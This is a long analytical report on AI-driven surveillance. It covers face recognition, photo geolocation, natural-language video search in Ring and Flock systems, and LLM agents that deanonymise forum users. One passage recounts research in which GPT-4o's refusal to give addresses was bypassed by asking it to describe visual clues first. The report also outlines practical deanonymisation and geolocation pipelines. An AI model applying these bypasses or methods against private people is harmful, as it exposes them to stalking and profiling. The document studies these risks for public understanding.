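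The refusal disadvantaged blind people, among others. Be My Eyes, which makes tools for people with impaired vision, began testing GPT-4V in March 2023 with nearly 200 users, who took pictures with their phones and received descriptions. By September there were 16,000 testers, requesting 25,000 descriptions a day. They repeatedly asked what the people they met looked like, and some wanted descriptions of themselves or of relatives who had died. The Decoder reported that the service blurred all faces for a time. OpenAI then worked on letting it describe faces without naming the people, and said it hoped to find a way one day for blind users to identify people as sighted people do.

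In *How to get rid of the "I'm sorry, I can't help"*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that the model refused even requests unrelated to identity whenever a small part of a person appeared in a picture.

### Smart glasses

In autumn 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, showed that a determined person could identify strangers even if chatbots refused to recognize faces. Their system, I-XRAY, used ordinary Ray-Ban Meta glasses to stream video to Instagram. A program watched the stream, picked out faces and submitted them to PimEyes, whose chief executive had said in 2023 that its database held nearly three billion faces. PimEyes returned web pages with matching pictures. A language model extracted the likely name from those pages, and the program looked it up on people-search websites to find a home address, phone number and relatives.

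In a video of the system, the students greet strangers by name and mention details of their lives. They did not release the code, and the error rate cannot be determined from a video of successful matches. PimEyes matched the faces, and the language model only had to find a name in text, which is a routine chatbot task. A language model that refuses requests containing a face would therefore not prevent this use.

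Meta, which makes the glasses' software, later worked on a face recognition feature called NameTag. In June 2026, WIRED found code for it in the app that accompanies the glasses. *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) describes a feature that appeared designed to identify people seen by the camera. Meta had added core components as early as January but had apparently not switched them on, so there were no scans or misidentifications to count. The company maintained that it was only exploring the technology. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the app was on 50 million phones and that Meta removed the code one day after WIRED's report.

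Whether NameTag could identify strangers depends on its database. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was considering whether to recognise only people whom the wearer already knew on a Meta platform, or also strangers with public accounts on services such as Instagram. The first option would give Be My Eyes' testers much of what they wanted, since they mostly need to know which friend has walked into the room. The second would let any wearer do roughly what I-XRAY did, using photographs that users had labelled with their own names.

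### Mobile Fortify

US immigration officers already identify strangers with a phone. Mobile Fortify lets them photograph a face and search several government databases (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026, *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*). Its users include Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people inside the country. The technology came from the border, according to Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* (2025). Using it on the street changes the odds of a mistake, because an airport gate can compare a traveller with the few hundred people booked on a flight, while an officer in the street has no passenger list to narrow the search.

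A version for local police searches 250 million Department of Homeland Security photographs, according to Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (2026). Many of the people in such a collection were not suspected of anything and had simply crossed a border or applied for a visa. Officers can also scan people they have no prior reason to suspect. The tool's database therefore meets the definition of mass surveillance, and in many stops so does its use, even though officers scan one face at a time.

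Illinois and Chicago said in a January 2026 lawsuit that officers had used the app more than 100,000 times. Gurmu and colleagues write that the app was integral to Operation Metro Surge, an immigration campaign in Minnesota earlier that year, and cite the city of Minneapolis's estimate of 4,000 arrests. The number of those arrests that began with a scan is unknown.

In an Oregon court case, a border official testified that officers scanned a detained woman twice and that the app returned two different names, both wrong. The Department of Homeland Security says the app uses a deliberately high matching threshold. One case cannot establish an error rate, but it shows that the app can give officers in the field a wrong name. Tests by the US standards agency NIST in 2019 found that many face recognition algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Black and Asian faces as for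 white ones. Newer algorithms make fewer errors, but any remaining difference would most affect the Black migrants Gurmu and colleagues write about.

How officers use a match matters as much as how often matches are wrong. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told the committee that they treated an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of someone's status, and that an officer could disregard a birth certificate that contradicted it. If so, someone who is wrongly matched may be unable to correct the error with documents. The Department of Homeland Security also keeps the photographs for 15 years, including those of US citizens, even when a scan finds no match.

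The app is spreading beyond immigration officers. Cox (2026) reported in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* on plans to give potentially more than a thousand agencies an app that checks immigration status from a face. Raw Story puts the number at over 1,200 police departments in 32 states. Anderson (2026) found in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* that some local officers already had access by June 2026. With the app, an officer who stops someone over a broken tail light could also check their immigration status, which would once have required at least a phone call, if not a trip to a federal office.

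### Locating a photograph from its contents

People were very good at locating photographs before language models were. Players of GeoGuessr, an online game, see a street scene and guess where it is. They learn, for example, that short roadside posts with a reflector and a black cap stand in Austria and the former Yugoslavia. A multimodal model learns similar associations from the pictures and text in its training data. A reasoning model can also work through them in steps. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, could crop an image to enlarge a detail and search the web before it answered. It could read half a shop sign, look up the chain's branches and compare them with the street in the picture.

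Two years earlier, this hardly worked. OpenAI found that GPT-4V could generally name a city at best, which it considered somewhat reassuring because a city alone does not reveal where someone lives. In 2023, Bellingcat, a group of investigative journalists who often work out where photographs from conflict zones were taken, tested Microsoft's Bing chatbot and Google's Bard. Bing imitated the methods of human investigators but could not identify the locations on its own, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network.

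In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested how accurately the newer models could locate photographs. They took 500 photographs with iPhones in and around six Californian cities, including staged selfies, pictures of houses and reflections in car bodies. They asked 13 models for an address and gave the same task to 268 people recruited online, who could search the internet but had less than six months' experience of locating photographs. A guess counted as precise if it fell within 1,850 feet (564 metres), the distance that California's privacy law uses to define precise location. The table gives some of the single-guess results. The median miss covers only the photographs for which the model or person gave a usable address.

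| Who guessed | Photos answered | Median miss | Precise guesses, share of all photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert people | 99% | 37 km | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 4.6 km | 19.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 4.4 km | 17.4% |
| o3 | 81% | 5.5 km | 14.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open-weight) | 89% | 31 km | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24% | 30 km | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 0.4 km | 6.0% |

The best models were about three times as likely as the volunteers to make a precise guess. Allowed three guesses, GPT-5 placed 22% of the photographs within 564 metres. Luo and colleagues also combined response rate and accuracy in one score, which they call GLARE:

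GLARE = 100 × [H + V × log₂(A ÷ (π × median miss × mean miss))]

V is the share of photographs answered, A is the Earth's land area, and H, which is never more than 1, measures the information in whether the model answers. The logarithm is the number of times a guess halves the possible area. Without the factor of 100, GPT-5 scores 16.3 and the volunteers 13.1. That is a difference of about three halvings, so GPT-5 typically leaves an area to search that is about a ninth the size of the one the volunteers leave.

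Most of the models' answers were too imprecise to identify a specific home. Only about 22% of the addresses GPT-5 gave were within 564 metres of the true location. The models also did worse on the most sensitive pictures. The share of precise guesses was 11 percentage points lower for pictures of a home than for pictures of a person away from home, and another 3 points lower for pictures showing both a person and a home. Reflections were hardest, at 3.5%. The photographs may have been easier to locate than average, because the team deliberately included features such as house numbers and licence plates, and nearly all the pictures came from one state.

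The low response rates of GPT-4o and the Claude models suggest that some developers did withhold precise locations, at least partly, but this restraint was easy to undo. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to describe the visual clues before giving an address, it answered 74% of the requests it had previously left unanswered and made a precise guess for 12% of them. Claude Opus 4 answered 94% but made a precise guess for only 4%, so its weaker skill protected people more than its restraint did.

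Other defences did little better. Meta's classifier Llama Guard 4 labelled the pictures safe. Blurring the obvious clues left plants and architecture visible. Models instructed to protect privacy refused harmless questions but still answered risky ones. Adding specially computed noise to the images suppressed the answers but also made it harder for models to read text in the pictures.

In newer tests, the best models come close to expert players, at least at naming the country. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compared models with three top GeoGuessr players, including the reigning world champion, on 500 scenes from the game. The champion named the right country 97.3% of the time and the other two players 96.7% and 90%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91.2%, Gemini 3 Pro 90.4% and GPT-5 88.4%, while small open-weight models scored between 58% and 69%. OpenAI and Google have since released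 stronger models. Models that can use tools also answer "unknown" less often. The agent in *GEO-Detective* (2025) cut the share of such answers by more than half.

GeoRC also tested whether the models could give good reasons for their answers. A judging model scored each explanation from 0 to 100 by how well it agreed with an expert's. Experts' explanations averaged 57 when scored against one another's. GPT-4.1, the best model, scored 44, and some small open-weight models did little better than a model given the answer but not the picture. Models tended to name a place first and then find reasons for it, sometimes citing details that were not in the image. Someone who receives an address from such a model therefore cannot safely check it by reading the explanation. They have to compare the picture with the place itself, which takes some of the time the model was supposed to save.

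### GeoSpy's sales to police

Companies also sell models built only for this task. GeoSpy began around 2023 as a side project by Dan Heinen, an AI engineer at a defence company, and his twin brothers. Heinen told Silverman (2025, *AI-enabled geolocation*) that locating photographs with a general language model is like doing surgery with a chainsaw. GeoSpy's model was trained on millions of images and uses features such as soil, vegetation and the distance between buildings.

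GeoSpy, an AI tool that estimates where a photo was taken, was at first open to anyone. 404 Media's *The Powerful AI Tool That Cops (or Stalkers) Can Use* reported in January 2025 that members of the public had used it for months while its maker, Graylark Technologies of Boston, marketed it to police. The outlet's reporters opened a free account and uploaded a frame from a video of a man harassing a woman in a driverless taxi. FlowingData's *Geolocating photos automatically* (2025) recounts that GeoSpy correctly placed the frame in San Francisco from a hotel sign, the street signs and the buildings. The tool also identified New York as the likely setting of grainy security camera footage. Graylark then closed public access, according to heise online's *Graylark closes public access to AI tool for geolocation*.

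Closing the site kept stalkers out, but police could still buy access. An officer in the Los Angeles Police Department's robbery and homicide division asked for a single licence in October 2024, according to internal emails reported in 404 Media's *LAPD Eyes GeoSpy, an AI Tool That Can Geolocate Photos in Seconds*. The same article says the tool can sometimes find the exact address from a picture taken indoors with no view of the street. By February 2026, the department and the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office had both bought access to use in criminal investigations. These were the first confirmed police purchases, according to 404 Media's *Cops Are Buying ‘GeoSpy’, an AI That Geolocates Photos in Seconds*. The Miami-Dade emails describe a pilot with promising early tests, but they don't show that the tool solved cases. GeoSpy's *Catching a Fugitive in 20 Minutes* (2025) describes a police department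 finding a wanted man from one social media post, but the company wrote that account to sell its product.

Using GeoSpy to trace a fugitive who taunts the police online is targeted surveillance, and few people would object to it. A critic quoted by heise online distinguishes this from running the tool on masses of pictures to build a database of locations. Graylark's founder hinted at a broader use when he shared a video showing how GeoSpy could be used on undocumented immigrants in cities that limit cooperation with ICE, with Los Angeles as the example.

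The cost would not prevent this. At a hypothetical two cents a picture, locating ten million photographs from social media would cost $200,000. If the model performed as GPT-5 did in California, it would return 7.8 million addresses, 1.7 million of them precise and 6.1 million further off, with no reliable way to tell which were which. A single result would be poor evidence against anyone. But an agency with fifty pictures from the same account could look for a neighbourhood that kept recurring, which would make random errors matter less.

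### Why developers withheld faces but not places

In 2023, OpenAI had a reason to treat naming people and locating photographs differently, because GPT-4V recognised celebrities but could rarely identify a place more precisely than its city. That reason no longer applied by April 2025, but OpenAI's published safety tests for o3 included naming people but not locating photographs. The company told reporters at the time that visual reasoning could help with accessibility, research and identifying places in an emergency. It also said that it trained its models to refuse requests for private information and monitored for abuse.

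A location refusal would also be harder to design. A request to name a face is easy to recognise because the picture contains a face and the user asks whose it is. Locating a picture depends on reading signs and recognising plants and buildings, abilities the model also needs to tell a tourist what a menu says. A developer could still block the model from giving the street address of a private home without removing its knowledge of geography. But GPT-4o's behaviour in Luo and colleagues' experiment suggests that users can get around such a block by slightly changing the question.

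Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to obtain consent before collecting face measurements, and European law gives special protection to biometric data used to identify people. California treats precise location as sensitive, but its definition covers data derived from a device. It is debatable whether that includes an address that a model infers from the shape of a roof in a photograph.

Journalists have good uses for the function, such as checking whether a video of an airstrike shows the town its poster names. A model may notice a detail that a person overlooks. In June 2025, Bellingcat tested 20 models on 25 travel photographs. A few of OpenAI's models did slightly better than Google Lens, an image search tool, and the rest did worse, according to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025). Bellingcat repeated the test two months later with 24 models because new versions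 had appeared, as GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* found that models that got the location wrong often then got the date and photographer wrong too. The article recommends using models as a source of clues, not as a replacement for fact-checkers.

The narrow lead over Google Lens is an argument against restricting chatbots, because a stalker could have used the older tool. This argument is less convincing for ordinary pictures of homes, because Bellingcat used travel photographs, and image search works best on places that many people have already photographed. Another argument against restrictions is that they would achieve less each year. GeoVista, an open-source model from Tencent and several Chinese universities, zooms into pictures and searches the web much as o3 does. The Decoder's *GeoVista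 brings open-source AI geolocation to near-parity with top commercial models* compares it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller commercial model. Users can remove GeoVista's refusals, as they can with other downloadable models.

The evidence suggests that OpenAI's refusal to identify faces did little to restrict governments. ICE had its own photographs and bought matching software from a specialist, so a more permissive ChatGPT would have added almost nothing. The refusal probably did more to restrict private snooping. Without it, hundreds of millions of people could have asked a free chatbot to name well-known people and to compare a stranger's face with pictures they had collected. Some of them presumably used PimEyes instead, but having to find and pay for a separate service deters casual users, though nobody has measured how many.

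Meta has one of the largest collections of named faces in private hands. In 2021 it shut down Facebook's face recognition system and said it would delete the face measurements of more than a billion people. That decision removed more ability to identify strangers than any chatbot's refusal to name a face could, because chatbots never had such a collection. But Meta kept the photographs, and it can recompute the measurements whenever it decides to release a product like NameTag.

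## Searching camera footage in ordinary language

Investigators have to find a picture before they can identify the person in it. They used to look through camera footage themselves or use software that recognised a few kinds of object. With a vision-language model, which relates pictures to text, they can type a description of what they want to find. Amazon's doorbell company Ring uses AI to look for lost dogs across whole neighbourhoods, and American police search for people by typing descriptions of them.

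### How a model makes video searchable

Video consists of still pictures, usually 15 to 30 a second. A search system keeps a small sample of them, such as one every few seconds, and a neural network turns each into a vector. This resembles the semantic search of phone transcripts, except that the network must produce comparable vectors for pictures and sentences. Engineers train it on captioned pictures until each picture's vector is close to its own caption's vector and far from those of other captions. OpenAI trained CLIP, an influential 2021 model of this kind, on 400 million pairs of pictures and captions.

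Intel's *How It Works* describes a ready-made system that companies can install. It stores the vectors in a database and returns a ranked list of the videos closest to a typed question. A larger model then uses the top results to write an answer. The system can also raise an alert when new footage matches an earlier question.

Another method is to have the model describe the footage in words, then search those descriptions. NVIDIA's *How to Combine Vision-Language Models with Vector Search for Video* recommends storing both descriptions and vectors. Searching descriptions takes less computing and storage than searching every frame, but it misses any detail the model left out, such as the colour of a passer-by's shoes.

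Intel's suggested uses include finding a moment in a recorded lecture, editing films and reviewing security footage. To search street-camera footage instead of lectures, an operator only has to load different video. The system also runs open-weight models, so no developer sees the operator's questions.

As with face recognition, every match is wrong if the person sought never passed a camera. Vector search can also confuse who did what to whom. Tests in 2022 and 2023 found that models trained like CLIP often made this mistake. They might not distinguish a man handing a woman a bag from a woman handing a man a bag.

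### From objects to behaviour

Older video software could recognise only a fixed list of objects. Engineers collected thousands of labelled pictures of cars, bags or people and trained a detector to draw a box around each one. Adding a category meant collecting more pictures and training again. According to a Financial Times report quoted in Schneier's *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (2026), such tools offered a few dozen preset searches, while the new ones accept almost any question. The report's examples include two men handing a bag to each other, a person who changes clothes several times in a day, and a vehicle that keeps driving past the same spot.

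A single frame may show one person handing the bag to another. The other two searches require the software to recognise the same person or vehicle at different times and put the sightings in order. Intel's system splits complicated questions into several searches and combines the results. Each step can go wrong. For example, if the software mistakes two men in similar coats for one man, it may wrongly report that he changed his trousers.

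The Financial Times article, which covered Israel, Iran and Russia, also quoted a European official whose country uses the technology in its cities. The official called it "the holy grail of surveillance" and said, "We are able to look for behaviour, not objects". The passage does not name the country or the cities, or give an error rate. It is good evidence that at least one European government has such a system, but not that the system works as well as the official believes.

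Open-ended search also makes it harder to apply a common kind of legal limit, a list of what software may look for. For the 2024 Olympics, France allowed software to look for eight listed events, including abandoned bags and sudden crowd movements, and banned face recognition. A regulator can test how software handles eight events, but not every sentence an officer might type. In Kugler's *Could AI Supercharge the Government Surveillance Stack?*, Sarah Hamid of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns of a hypothetical search for everyone who attended a protest and where else they appear on the city's cameras.

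### How Ring's Search Party works

Ring first offered this kind of search within a single household's footage. *Ring Launches AI-Powered Smart Video Search* (Kuhn, 2024) announced a feature that let customers find out when the children came home or what had knocked over the bins. Customers could search for people, vehicles and some activities, such as running and riding, and a filter blocked harmful queries. Ring offered the feature in a $19.99-a-month subscription.

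Search Party, which Ring launched in autumn 2025, searches many households' cameras for one animal. According to Ring's *Keeping your community safe with Search Party*, it works like this:

1. Someone reports a missing dog in the Ring app. Amazon later opened this to people in the United States who own no Ring camera.
2. Nearby outdoor cameras that take part start looking for the dog automatically. The software compares its breed, size, fur and markings, and takes account of when and where it escaped.
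3. If it finds a possible match, Ring sends the camera's owner a picture of the missing dog and the owner's own footage.
4. The owner decides whether to contact the neighbour, share the video or ignore the alert.
5. The search ends after a few hours unless the person who started it says that they are still looking.

Ring's Search Party feature is on by default, as Consumer Reports and Popular Science's *How the Ring Search Party feature works* confirm. Ring's help page explains how to turn it off for each camera but does not mention the default setting. Popular Science adds that the feature requires cloud storage and analyses clips recorded when the cameras detected motion, rather than live video.

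The footage has therefore left the home before anyone reports a dog missing. Ring encrypts it on the way to its servers and in storage, but Ring's technical paper *Throw Away the Key Encryption* (2026) acknowledges that the company's own cloud services can access the video under this arrangement. The neighbour receives nothing unless the camera's owner chooses to share it. Both descriptions of Search Party that circulated in 2026 were partly right, because Ring sends no footage to strangers without permission but does analyse footage from people who never agreed to a particular search.

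Amazon says Search Party has reunited more than one dog a day with its owners. People posted over a million reports of lost or found pets in the app in a year, or about 2,700 a day. The comparison is rough, because the reports include other animals and many lost dogs never pass a Ring camera, but it suggests that Search Party finds only a small proportion of missing pets. Ring publishes no figures for false alerts, which do little harm when the worst result is that a neighbour looks at the wrong dog.

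### The advertisement and the Flock partnership

Ring promoted Search Party in a 30-second advertisement during the Super Bowl on 8 February 2026. An animation showed beams spreading from house after house as the cameras looked for a dog. Senator Ed Markey wrote that the feature was about mass surveillance, not dogs, and some customers filmed themselves smashing their cameras.

The public anger also drew attention to Ring's planned partnership with Flock Safety, which sells licence plate cameras to police. The partnership concerned Community Requests, a feature through which police ask residents for video from a certain time and place. Flock would have verified and logged the requests, but would not have had access to Search Party, which is a separate feature. Residents choose what to send, and Community Requests uses neither AI nor face recognition, according to *The Ring Super Bowl Ad*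 in technology journalist David Pogue's newsletter, pogueman. But critics feared that the footage could reach immigration officers through local police.

On 12 February Ring (2026) announced that it and Flock had jointly cancelled the plan because it would take more time and resources than expected. They had never connected their systems, so Flock had received no Ring videos. Senator Markey's office (2026) welcomed the decision but linked it to the public backlash. The timing makes the backlash a more convincing explanation than the one Ring gave, although both could be true. The cancellation did not affect Search Party, and police could still send Community Requests through another company, Axon.

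Jamie Siminoff, Ring's founder, told pogueman that people who did not know how the feature worked had overreacted. Ring had emailed tens of millions of customers about it the previous September and received no complaints. He said he would now change the animation to show an owner receiving an alert and deciding what to do. This answers the fear that Ring hands out people's videos, but not the ACLU of Utah's objection that Ring searches the footage of every customer who has not opted out. The lack of complaints is weak evidence of consent, since many customers probably never read the email.

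Siminoff's earlier plans made the assurances harder to accept. In an internal email from October 2025 obtained by 404 Media, he wrote that Ring had introduced the feature "first for finding dogs". TechRadar's *Ring says its leaked plan to 'zero out crime in neighborhoods' doesn't* quotes him as predicting that Ring could one day eliminate neighbourhood crime. According to Android Authority, Ring replied that he was describing the long-term potential of several technologies, and that Search Party was limited to lost pets and used no human biometrics. Siminoff has also considered a version for missing children and people with dementia, though he said Ring was "not at all actively working on it".

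### If the query were a person

To search for a person, Ring would need to replace the dog's picture with a photograph or description and use software that compares people. Clothing and build might be enough for a search lasting a few hours. Matching a face to a name would make the search more reliable and let it continue after the person changed clothes. Neither method would require new technology, because Smart Video Search already finds people in one customer's recordings and Ring offers face recognition as a separate feature. The cameras, stored clips and alerts could stay as they are.

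Ring would also have to decide who could start a search and who would receive the results. An abusive husband could report his wife missing in order to find her, so the company would presumably ask the police to confirm each case. If the alert went to the police instead of the camera's owner, the owner could no longer choose whether to share the footage. Ring can already send pictures to an outside organisation. During a wildfire, owners can agree to send repeated snapshots, with the camera's location, to the non-profit Watch Duty for up to 24 hours at a time.

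The safeguards differ in how easily Ring could remove them:

| Safeguard | Type | Its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for dogs, not people | Policy | Ring can add a new kind of search |
| Searches end after a few hours | Policy, built into the app | Ring can lengthen them, and users can renew them |
| The owner decides whether to share | Policy, built into the app | Police can use a warrant, and Ring may hand over video in a life-threatening emergency |
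| Owners can turn the feature off | Policy, built into the app | It is on until they do |
| Ring deletes its decryption keys after 24 hours | Technical | Ring can process new footage before then |
| End-to-end encryption | Technical | Owners must turn it on and give up video search |

The 24-hour limit is part of a new default encryption system that Ring began introducing in September 2026. Cameras or Ring's servers encrypt the video with keys that change every five minutes. Ring can use its copies of the keys only for features active on the customer's account, and it destroys them after a day. To process an older recording, Ring needs the customer's app to send the key again. This would make it much harder to search last month's footage for somebody who became a suspect today, but it would do less to prevent a search for someone who walked past this morning. Ring also writes the app and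 defines the features, so customers must still trust it not to weaken the protection in an update.

End-to-end encryption is stronger because Ring never receives a key and so cannot analyse the video. Ring has offered it since 2021, but Mozilla Foundation's *Ring Doorbell Pro Privacy Review* notes that the company leaves it off by default and does not explain the difference during setup. Customers who turn it on lose AI search and person detection, because the encryption blocks useful analysis of the video along with harmful analysis.

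### Police searches with Flock

Flock already lets police search for people, a feature Ring says it does not plan to offer. Flock's cameras record every passing vehicle, and thousands of agencies in 49 states can use the network. Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025) reports that in August 2025 Flock announced tools for investigating crimes using ordinary language.

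With Flock Safety's *Flock FreeForm*, an officer can type "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat" to search video from the department's own cameras. Where the owners allow it, the search also covers cameras belonging to other agencies, businesses and universities. Officers can ask for an alert when a new match appears. One police operator quoted by the company said a search for a car might otherwise mean looking through 6,000 results, while FreeForm returned three. This testimonial shows how much time the tool can save, but not how often its results include the right car.

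404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found from search data that police have used FreeForm to look for people at least hundreds of times. They looked for a person on a skateboard, a heavy-set man in a black and white hat, and someone in an orange vest and construction hat. Some searches mentioned race or signs of political affiliation. A single search could cover many hundreds of cameras.

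The same software can search for a robber in a particular hat or for anyone displaying a political slogan. The first search targets a suspect, although the software has to examine everyone who passed. The second selects a group whose members need not be suspected of anything. Because FreeForm does not use face recognition, it avoids some legal restrictions and some mistakes. But clothing is a poor identifier, and an officer with a vague description may stop the first person who fits it.

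Neither company publishes the precision or recall of its searches for people. More is known about officers who misuse the cameras. Rankin and Lauer (2026), in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better about (not) giving your*, cite a Washington Post count of nearly 50 cases in which police were charged with or accused of unauthorised use. Many had tracked partners, former partners or relatives. In August, the police department in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees after an optional Flock audit tool exposed improper searches. These cases concern the camera system in general, not FreeForm specifically.

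Flock responded by making the audit tool compulsory from January 2027. The tool will lock out users whose searches look abnormal until someone reviews them. Officers will have to enter a case code before each search, and emergency exceptions will trigger a review. Flock is also cutting the standard storage period from 30 days to seven, except for evidence in a case. Cities will be able to choose which offences outside agencies may search for, and could exclude immigration enforcement.

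The shorter storage period is the most reliable of these changes, because nobody can search deleted footage. Requiring a case code makes casual misuse riskier, but an officer could enter the code of an unrelated case, and a single search for an ex-wife may not look abnormal. Robert Frommer, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, which has sued over the cameras, called the changes "window dressing" because police would still decide whom to search for without a judge. Chuck Wexler of the Police Executive Research Forum thought that departments' own rules would matter more than the company's changes. Searches in ordinary language can be easier to audit, because the log shows when a query mentions someone's race or politics, whereas a licence plate number reveals little about why an officer searched for it.

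Fortune (2026) reported in March that Ring's advertisement had made people wary of Flock's network too, even though it showed none of Flock's technology. By August, more than 50 agencies or local governments had cancelled, suspended or rejected Flock contracts or switched off its cameras that year, according to a count by the campaign group DeFlock.

### What watching every camera would cost

Suppose a model examines one frame every ten seconds. That makes 8,640 frames per camera per day. If each frame takes 1,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $0.10, the calculation is:

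8,640 frames × 1,000 tokens × $0.10 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.86 per camera per day

For 100 million cameras, this comes to about $31.5 billion a year. In 2025, Google charged $0.10 per million input tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its cheapest models, and OpenAI charged half that for GPT-5 nano. Written descriptions would add about $6.3 billion a year, at 50 tokens a frame and $0.40 per million output tokens.

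An operator can reduce the total by skipping frames in which nothing moves, as Ring does by recording clips, and reduce it further by using a small model that only produces vectors. The table assumes that motion occurs during 5% of the day and that a processor rented for $2 an hour can handle 1,000 frames a second with such a model.

| Method | Per camera per day | 100 million cameras per year |
|---|---|---|
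| Every sampled frame at $0.10 per million tokens | $0.86 | $31.5 billion |
| Every sampled frame at $0.05 | $0.43 | $15.8 billion |
| Only frames with motion, at $0.10 | $0.04 | $1.6 billion |
| Small model, every sampled frame | $0.005 | $175 million |
| Small model, only frames with motion | $0.0002 | $8.8 million |

The most expensive method costs more than 3,000 times as much as the cheapest, but the cheapest supports only simple searches, and an operator would still need a larger model to examine the results. Sampling every ten seconds also misses a lot, because a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 140 metres between frames and may never appear in one. Taking a frame every second while something is moving would catch more cars, but would make the third method ten times as expensive.

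A city with 10,000 cameras would pay about $3.2 million a year for the first method and $158,000 for the third. The price of AI would therefore stop few police departments, even if it stopped a national programme with 100 million cameras.

Getting access to the cameras is harder. Shops, transport companies and homeowners own most of them, so a government would need the owners' consent, a law requiring access, or a company that already collects the video. Ring is unusual because it stores footage from many homes in one place and its customers pay for the service. Bandwidth is another obstacle. If 100 million cameras each sent a 100-kilobyte frame every ten seconds, they would send about 86 million gigabytes a day. Cameras that computed the vectors themselves could send about a hundredth as much, but many older ones don't have a processor that can do this.

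Checking false alarms could cost more than the computing. Even with a motion filter, 100 million cameras would produce 43 billion frames a day. If one in a million wrongly matched a query, analysts would receive 43,200 false alarms daily. At 30 seconds each and $50 an hour, checking them would cost $6.6 million a year for a single continuous search. Two searches would cost more than running the small model on every camera. One in a million is optimistic for a query such as "man in a dark coat", which would correctly match a large part of the male population in winter.

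## Linking anonymous accounts to real people

Someone who posts on a web forum for years under an invented name leaves many clues, such as a city, a job or the age of a child. Finding the real person behind such an account, or behind a record without a name, is called deanonymisation. For a long time, most people could rely on nobody making the effort, because it could take an investigator hours to read the posts, work out what kind of person had written them and look for someone who fitted.

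American law calls this protection practical obscurity, and European judges have recognised something similar. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2014 case in which the Court of Justice of the European Union ordered Google to stop listing a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debt. The court reasoned that a search engine can intrude on someone's privacy by gathering facts that are already public.

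### From film ratings to forum posts

The best-known deanonymisation before language models used film ratings. In 2006, Netflix published the ratings of hundreds of thousands of customers, without names, and offered a prize for better recommendations. Two researchers, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, showed that they could match some of these customers to public profiles on the film website IMDb. Their program compared which films two people had rated, how many stars they gave and when. A shared film counted for more if few other people had rated it:

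weight of a film = 1 ÷ log(number of people who rated it)

A film with 100 ratings therefore counts two and a half times as much as one with 100,000.

The program needed structured data, such as a table of films, star ratings and dates. It could not have extracted a rating from a forum post in which a user wrote that a sequel nearly put them to sleep.

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated the Netflix attack with AI agents that received only general instructions. Each agent had to find one customer among 1,000 from a few ratings with slightly altered stars and dates. With eight ratings, both GPT-5 and the older program were right at least 98% of the time. With only two, GPT-5 found 79% of customers, the older program 56% to 60%, and Claude 4.5 53%. Nobody had to design a matching formula for the agents, though they were not always more accurate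 than the older program.

Language models can also infer personal details from ordinary prose. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight personal traits. GPT-4, the best model, was right on its first guess 85.5% of the time overall, including 86.2% for location, 78.3% for age and 62.5% for income. In one example, a commuter complained about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, which is known for this manoeuvre. The researchers had spent about 112 hours labelling the profiles by hand. They estimated that the models were 240 times as fast, which implies about half an hour for the same work, and cost a hundredth as much.

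The researchers assigned the labels using their own judgment, so these figures measure agreement with a careful reader who could be wrong about the users. A list of traits also doesn't identify a person by itself.

### An agent that looks for the name

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) automated the search for the person behind an anonymous account in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They gave an agent with web access a summary of what a person had posted. The agent searched for people who matched it, compared the evidence, and either named someone or gave no answer.

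The researchers tested the agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities they knew because the users had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They first had a model remove names, web addresses and other direct identifiers from what the users had written. The agent named 226 of the users correctly and 25 incorrectly, a recall of 67% and a precision of 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

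The agent did less well on Reddit. It identified 13 of 25 academics, with 72% precision. In a forum for software engineers, it identified 9 of 36 people who had asked for advice on their CVs, with 90% precision. Many of the engineers had described their careers in terms that would fit thousands of other engineers.

### Matching two collections of profiles

The researchers could not inspect how the agent's search engine worked, so they designed a second, four-step method that compares two fixed collections of profiles, such as the accounts on two websites.

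1. **Extraction.** A model summarises the details in each person's posts that might identify them.
2. **Search.** Software finds the profiles with the most similar summaries by comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers used in semantic search.
3. **Reasoning.** A model reads the best candidates, between 15 and 100 of them, and picks the likeliest. In two of the three tests, a stronger model then verified the choice.
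4. **Calibration.** The system estimates how much confidence each match deserves, and the operator discards those below a threshold.

Lermen and colleagues set this threshold to reach a fixed precision and report how many people the method then finds. At 99% precision, one reported match in a hundred is wrong.

| Profiles matched | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision | Netflix-style method at 99% |
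|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles with Hacker News accounts | 89,000 | 54% | 45% | 0.1% |
| Reddit users' posts in a large film forum with their posts in smaller ones | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
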